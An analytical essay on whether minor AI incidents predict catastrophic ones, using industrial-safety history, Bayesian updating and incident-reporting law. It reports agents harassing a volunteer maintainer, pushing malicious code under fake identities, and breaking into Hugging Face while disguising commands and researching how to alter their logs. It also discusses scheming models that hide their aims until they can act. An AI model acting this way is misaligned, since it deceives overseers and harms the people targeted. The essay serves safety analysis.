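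## Whether small incidents tell us anything about large ones

Safety engineers have disagreed since the 1930s about what minor accidents reveal about disasters. They have more evidence to work with than AI researchers do, because factories and refineries have had many of both.

### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich believed that accidents at all three levels mostly had the same causes, so a factory could learn to prevent major injuries by studying minor ones. Many managers concluded that cutting small accidents would cut serious ones in proportion. If the same were true of AI, stopping agents from insulting people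 would also make a catastrophe less likely.

Manuele, a safety consultant, calls this inference a myth in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). He couldn't find Heinrich's data, and Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, said he had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also kept changing his description of the 330 accidents without explaining why. In the first edition they all had the same cause, but by the third they were of the same kind and involved the same person. His ratio can't be right for many kinds of accident. A construction worker who backs into an open hole on the tenth floor will probably die, but the ratio gives him a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt. Heinrich also counted any case reported to an insurer as a "major injury", so most of the cases at the top of his triangle were not deaths or even fractures.

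Insurance records give better evidence. American workers' compensation claims became 54.7% less frequent between 1991 and 2008. But Manuele found that between 1999 and 2003, claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. Serious injuries still became rarer, so the records are evidence against a proportional link between small and serious injuries, but not against a weaker one. Manuele makes an exception for accidents involving a powerful source of energy, such as heavy vehicles or live electrical equipment, where frequent small accidents may predict severe ones.

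### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), a drain valve stayed closed for more than three hours while a tower filled with flammable liquid. A faulty gauge showed the level below nine feet and falling while it was actually rising to 158 feet. About 7,600 gallons of the liquid shot out of a vent in under two minutes, and an idling pickup truck ignited its vapor. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

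BP set up an independent panel under former secretary of state James Baker to examine safety at its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker, from process safety, which covers leaks and equipment failures that can kill many. BP had greatly improved its injury rates and took this as a sign that its processes were safe too, although a refinery can prevent falls without fixing faulty equipment. The panel concluded that the injury figures had created "a false sense of confidence".

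However, some smaller events at Texas City did give a warning. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier releases of flammable vapor from the drum involved in the explosion, and BP had investigated only three of them. Liquid levels in the tower had been abnormally high during almost every start-up since 2000, and BP had investigated none of those start-ups. Unlike a sprained ankle, an earlier release could have become a disaster with one small change, such as a truck idling nearby.

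### Slips and leaks among AI incidents

MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh looks more like the sprained ankle, because it is hard to think of one or two changes that would have made a blog post about a volunteer lead to mass death.

The July run in which Mythos 5 used fake identities to push malicious code is closer to a vapor release. A more trusting maintainer might have accepted the code, which could then have reached everyone who installed the project. The agents at Hugging Face were already inside another company's computers.

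A developer that took a drop in complaints about rude agents as proof of safety would repeat BP's mistake. Training can make a model more polite without changing whether it would sabotage its operator's work.

The February case may reveal more about people than about models. Manuele cites the psychologist James Reason, who argued that poor design and gaps in supervision can go unnoticed for years until they combine with a local event to cause a major accident. The agents in the February attack and the Hugging Face break-in probably acted for different reasons, but in both cases nobody was watching them. More supervision could prevent both small and large harms, at least while people can still stop the harmful behavior they see.

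This supports the view, which Kapoor and Narayanan largely hold, that small failures will reveal fixable causes in time. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful public sign of trouble before a catastrophe. It argues that this assumption is weaker now, partly because AI systems' abilities have turned out to be uneven. The events of 2026 support this, since agents have done many alarming things but have been unable to take over more than some servers.

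### Aims that a system could hide

The opposing argument is that the worst failures would not appear early. Suppose a system has an aim that its developers would remove if they found it. A system that understood this would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it, and to act on the aim only when it expected to succeed. Until then, it would pass the same tests as a safe system. The failures we see would come from systems too weak or careless to hide them, and fixing those failures would do nothing about the hidden ones.

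AI safety researchers call this scheming. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated about a 25% chance that the first AI systems able to replace top human experts will be scheming. Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, also stressed that it is important to ask how far evidence will resolve this uncertainty before such systems arrive.

However, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* observes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 know a lot about how developers train AI and write out long chains of reasoning, where they could plan a takeover. Yet their reasoning during ordinary training showed no signs of scheming, even in a version whose developer had put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. This is reassuring about that generation of models, provided that a scheming model would have written its plans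 down.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide some of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own runs. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one command as a different one. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts, and all the disguises the investigators saw were small in scale. The case shows that agents can learn to conceal their actions just to pass a test. It also shows that people can catch some early attempts, although nobody knows how many they missed.

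The argument from concealed aims is hard to test because a model hiding its aims would behave well. The argument is also less convincing if it means there will be no warning at all. Companies train many models and run millions of copies, so every model with a hidden aim would have to be good at hiding it from the start. It seems more likely that some would be caught, though people might then wrongly conclude that they had caught them all.

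A reader of *Tech Things* felt "perversely comforted" that the failure was so human, and had a point, since people have a lot of experience with vain and touchy colleagues. But that experience is no comfort about an AI with a hidden aim, which would seem to behave well until it was too late. And although MJ Rathbun's failure seems human, nobody understands it. Theahura acknowledges that the story had "a reasonable ending" but calls the trend "terrifying".

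### How far one incident should move a belief

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an incident should change someone's mind. Suppose there are only two possibilities. On the scaling view, the failure behind the February attack will cause a catastrophe in more capable systems. On the ordinary view, such incidents come from careless set-ups and will stay small. Suppose also, using made-up numbers, that someone starts out 10% confident in the scaling view, and thinks an incident like this one was 90% likely if that view is right and 60% likely if the ordinary view is right.

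Suppose the scaling view is right in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, and the incident happens in 90 of those 100. The ordinary view is right in the other 900, and the incident happens in 540 of those. The scaling view is then right in 90 of the 630 worlds where the incident happens, so the person's confidence in it should rise only from 10% to about 14%.

If the incident was instead 50% likely on the scaling view and 5% likely on the ordinary view, it happens in 50 worlds where the scaling view is true and 45 where the ordinary view is true, so confidence in the scaling view should rise to about 53%. The table also includes a case in which both sides were nearly certain that such an incident would happen.

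| Chance of the incident on the scaling view | Chance on the ordinary view | Confidence in the scaling view after the incident | Confidence if no incident had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |
| 99% | 95% | 10% | 2% |

The ratio between the two chances determines how much the incident should change someone's confidence. A confidence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the incident multiplies those odds by 1.5 in the top row and by 10 in the second. In the bottom row the ratio is close to 1 because both sides expected the incident, so it barely changes the odds and can't settle their argument, however shocking it is.

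Readers can use the last column to check any claim that the incident supports a particular view. If the attack counts in favor of the scaling view, a year without such an attack must count against it. Someone who would have been just as worried after a quiet year has no reason to be more worried now. People who expect dangerous systems to hide their aims have particular reason to be careful about citing the attack, because a system that was good at hiding would not have published an angry essay and a log of how it was written.

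The top row probably fits the February attack better than the second. OpenClaw was running on a huge number of computers, its users were giving their agents strong personalities, and language models had been able to write insults for years. Even someone who thought this was harmless in the long run should have expected an agent to attack somebody soon. Many people who hold the ordinary view would have thought a more narrowly described incident less likely: an attack that nobody ordered, by an agent with fairly tame instructions and no jailbreak. But it is easy to pick a description afterwards that suits one's case, and people who had read about the blackmail experiments of 2025 may not have been surprised even by this one.

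The evidence is weaker still because the agent may not have acted by itself. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that it did. If an attack that a human ordered or faked is no evidence either way, the estimate that rose to 53% rises only to about 42%, and the one that rose to 14% rises only to about 13%.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up. Three independent incidents, each 1.5 times as likely if the scaling view is true, would raise confidence in that view from 10% to 27%. But incidents of the same kind are rarely independent. Once one agent has attacked a maintainer, both sides should expect more such attacks, so the next one is weaker evidence.

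The summer's break-ins seem to have been stronger evidence, partly because they surprised skeptics. Kapoor and Narayanan publicly revised parts of their theory afterward.

### What makes an incident a warning shot

People disagree about how bad a warning shot has to be. *Warning shot*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's forum, defines it as a global catastrophe that makes people more concerned about later ones, and calls anything smaller a "warning sign". No AI incident of 2026 meets that definition. Most writers now use the term more loosely, as Shambaugh did when he applied it to his own case.

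*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists features that make a warning shot effective. It has to come early enough for people to respond, make a strong impression, and happen suddenly, because people get used to gradual change. It also has to be unexpected, because under Bayes' rule an event people already expected changes their beliefs little. The February attack was early and sudden, but it made a strong impression mainly on programmers and people who already followed AI closely.

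The February case also wasn't a "clean" warning shot, because anyone who wanted to dismiss it could blame the operator. *What happened*, a newsletter article about the Hugging Face break-in, uses that term for incidents in which AI is unambiguously at the center. It describes the break-in as a clear warning for policymakers, and the break-in is certainly a cleaner case, since nobody has suggested that a human told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

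Even a clear case may not persuade people who don't know what it would be a warning of. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that most of the thinking needed to recognize a warning happens before the event. Its author took the release of ChatGPT as a warning, but only after years of thinking about what such a system would imply. The essay adds that society has already "flubbed" several warnings because experts couldn't agree on what was happening. The response to MJ Rathbun failed in the same way.

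### What the warnings changed

The February attack seems to have changed little outside open-source software. Theahura hoped for congressional inquiries, but complained within weeks that the story had dropped out of the news. California and New York had passed their laws on catastrophic risk before the attack.

The summer's incidents had more effect. *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a New York Times article republished in The Star, describes how its writer's mind changed. The writer met Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in May and decided that writing about AI as a threat to human survival would be premature at best, but took up the subject after the Hugging Face break-in. Soares told the writer that AI systems were not yet such a threat, "but that's the trajectory we're on". The article also mentions a July open letter in which more than 1,300 people at OpenAI,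 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The letter is weaker evidence that the incidents changed minds, because many of the signatories may already have been worried.

By early August, a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Amodei made the break-in central to his argument for slowing AI development.

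Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and reported that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. One of the three investigators said, as a personal opinion, something to the effect that the attack might be the last warning before a disaster. The investigator reasoned that these agents were trying to fool an automated grader rather than people, and that later agents could hide their tracks better while companies played down what had happened. Some people online have attributed the claim about a last warning to METR, but it isn't in the summary of findings that Wijk and colleagues published.

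The attack on RubyGems and the false tip in Philadelphia became public after this incident did, although both happened in July or earlier. But outsiders took four months to connect the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, which supports the worry that future warnings will be harder to see.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares's book, is less definite. It says that it isn't easy to predict whether major events will raise more alarm, but that society isn't prepared to take full advantage of them. One reason it gives is that nobody can analyze in detail what went wrong inside an AI system.

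### Who counts the incidents

Estimating how often small incidents lead to large ones would require a count of both. The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, whose numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. It relies heavily on news reports and includes very different kinds of events. Entries that month included a medical transcription tool that falsely recorded that a patient used illegal drugs, a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbor, and a knife attack in Zürich that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan. Another entry, about a Kansas police lieutenant who tracked his estranged wife with license-plate readers, linked to a news report from 2022.

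A collection like this is useful for finding cases, but not for calculating rates. Its entries depend on what journalists notice and when somebody submits a case, so a rise in entries may only reflect more interest. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that identifies incidents automatically from news coverage and has the same limitation. Shambaugh's case is well known because he wrote about it. A maintainer who deleted a similar post and said nothing would not appear in either collection.

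Laws could produce better records, but mainly of serious incidents at large companies. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she said developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On that wording, a developer that is slow to decide also delays its deadline. MJ Rathbun's attack would almost certainly not have qualified as a critical safety incident. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says that members of the public can report incidents too. A report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

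Matias and Zhang identify several gaps in the act. It covers models largely according to the resources used to train them, although an agent's danger also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. Developers of downloadable models often can't see what happens once other people run them, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone involved in deployment. There are no agreed standards for reporting an incident or analyzing it afterwards. The act also gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, which cheaper reporting and strict conflict-of-interest rules could partly offset. Matias and Zhang also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

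MJ Rathbun fell into most of these gaps, since a private individual ran it on models from several companies.

State reporting rules may not last either. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, that would override the incident-reporting parts of the California and New York laws. If a court struck down the bill's own transparency rules, the ban on state rules could survive with nothing to replace them.

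### Records that would test the link

For the February case, the most useful records would be the operator's private messages to the agent, a dated history of changes to its personality file, and a log of which model wrote the post. Together they could show whether someone had ordered the attack and would let researchers rerun the agent under the same conditions.

METR has proposed a broader list of questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other agents. It also wants them to ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which bears directly on whether a small incident could have been a large one. Finally, it wants them to find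 out whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. If the same training had made a model both smear people and sabotage its operators, that would be good evidence that the two behaviors have a common cause.

Investigators would need much more access than they have had so far. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review of the Hugging Face attack, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They also admit that they worded some things so as not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law for serious incidents.

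Even thorough investigations of individual incidents would leave out the cases in which nothing happened. To test whether minor misconduct predicts major misconduct, researchers would need to follow many models through successive versions and measure how often each one insults or smears people, and how often it deceives or sabotages its operators when it has the chance. The records would have to include near misses, such as an attack that an agent drafted and a human refused to publish. If developers trained a model only to stop attacking people, and its rate of sabotage also fell, studying harassment would be useful for preventing more serious harm. If sabotage stayed just as common, harassment figures would be a misleading guide to the risk of sabotage, as BP's injury rates were to the risk of a major accident.
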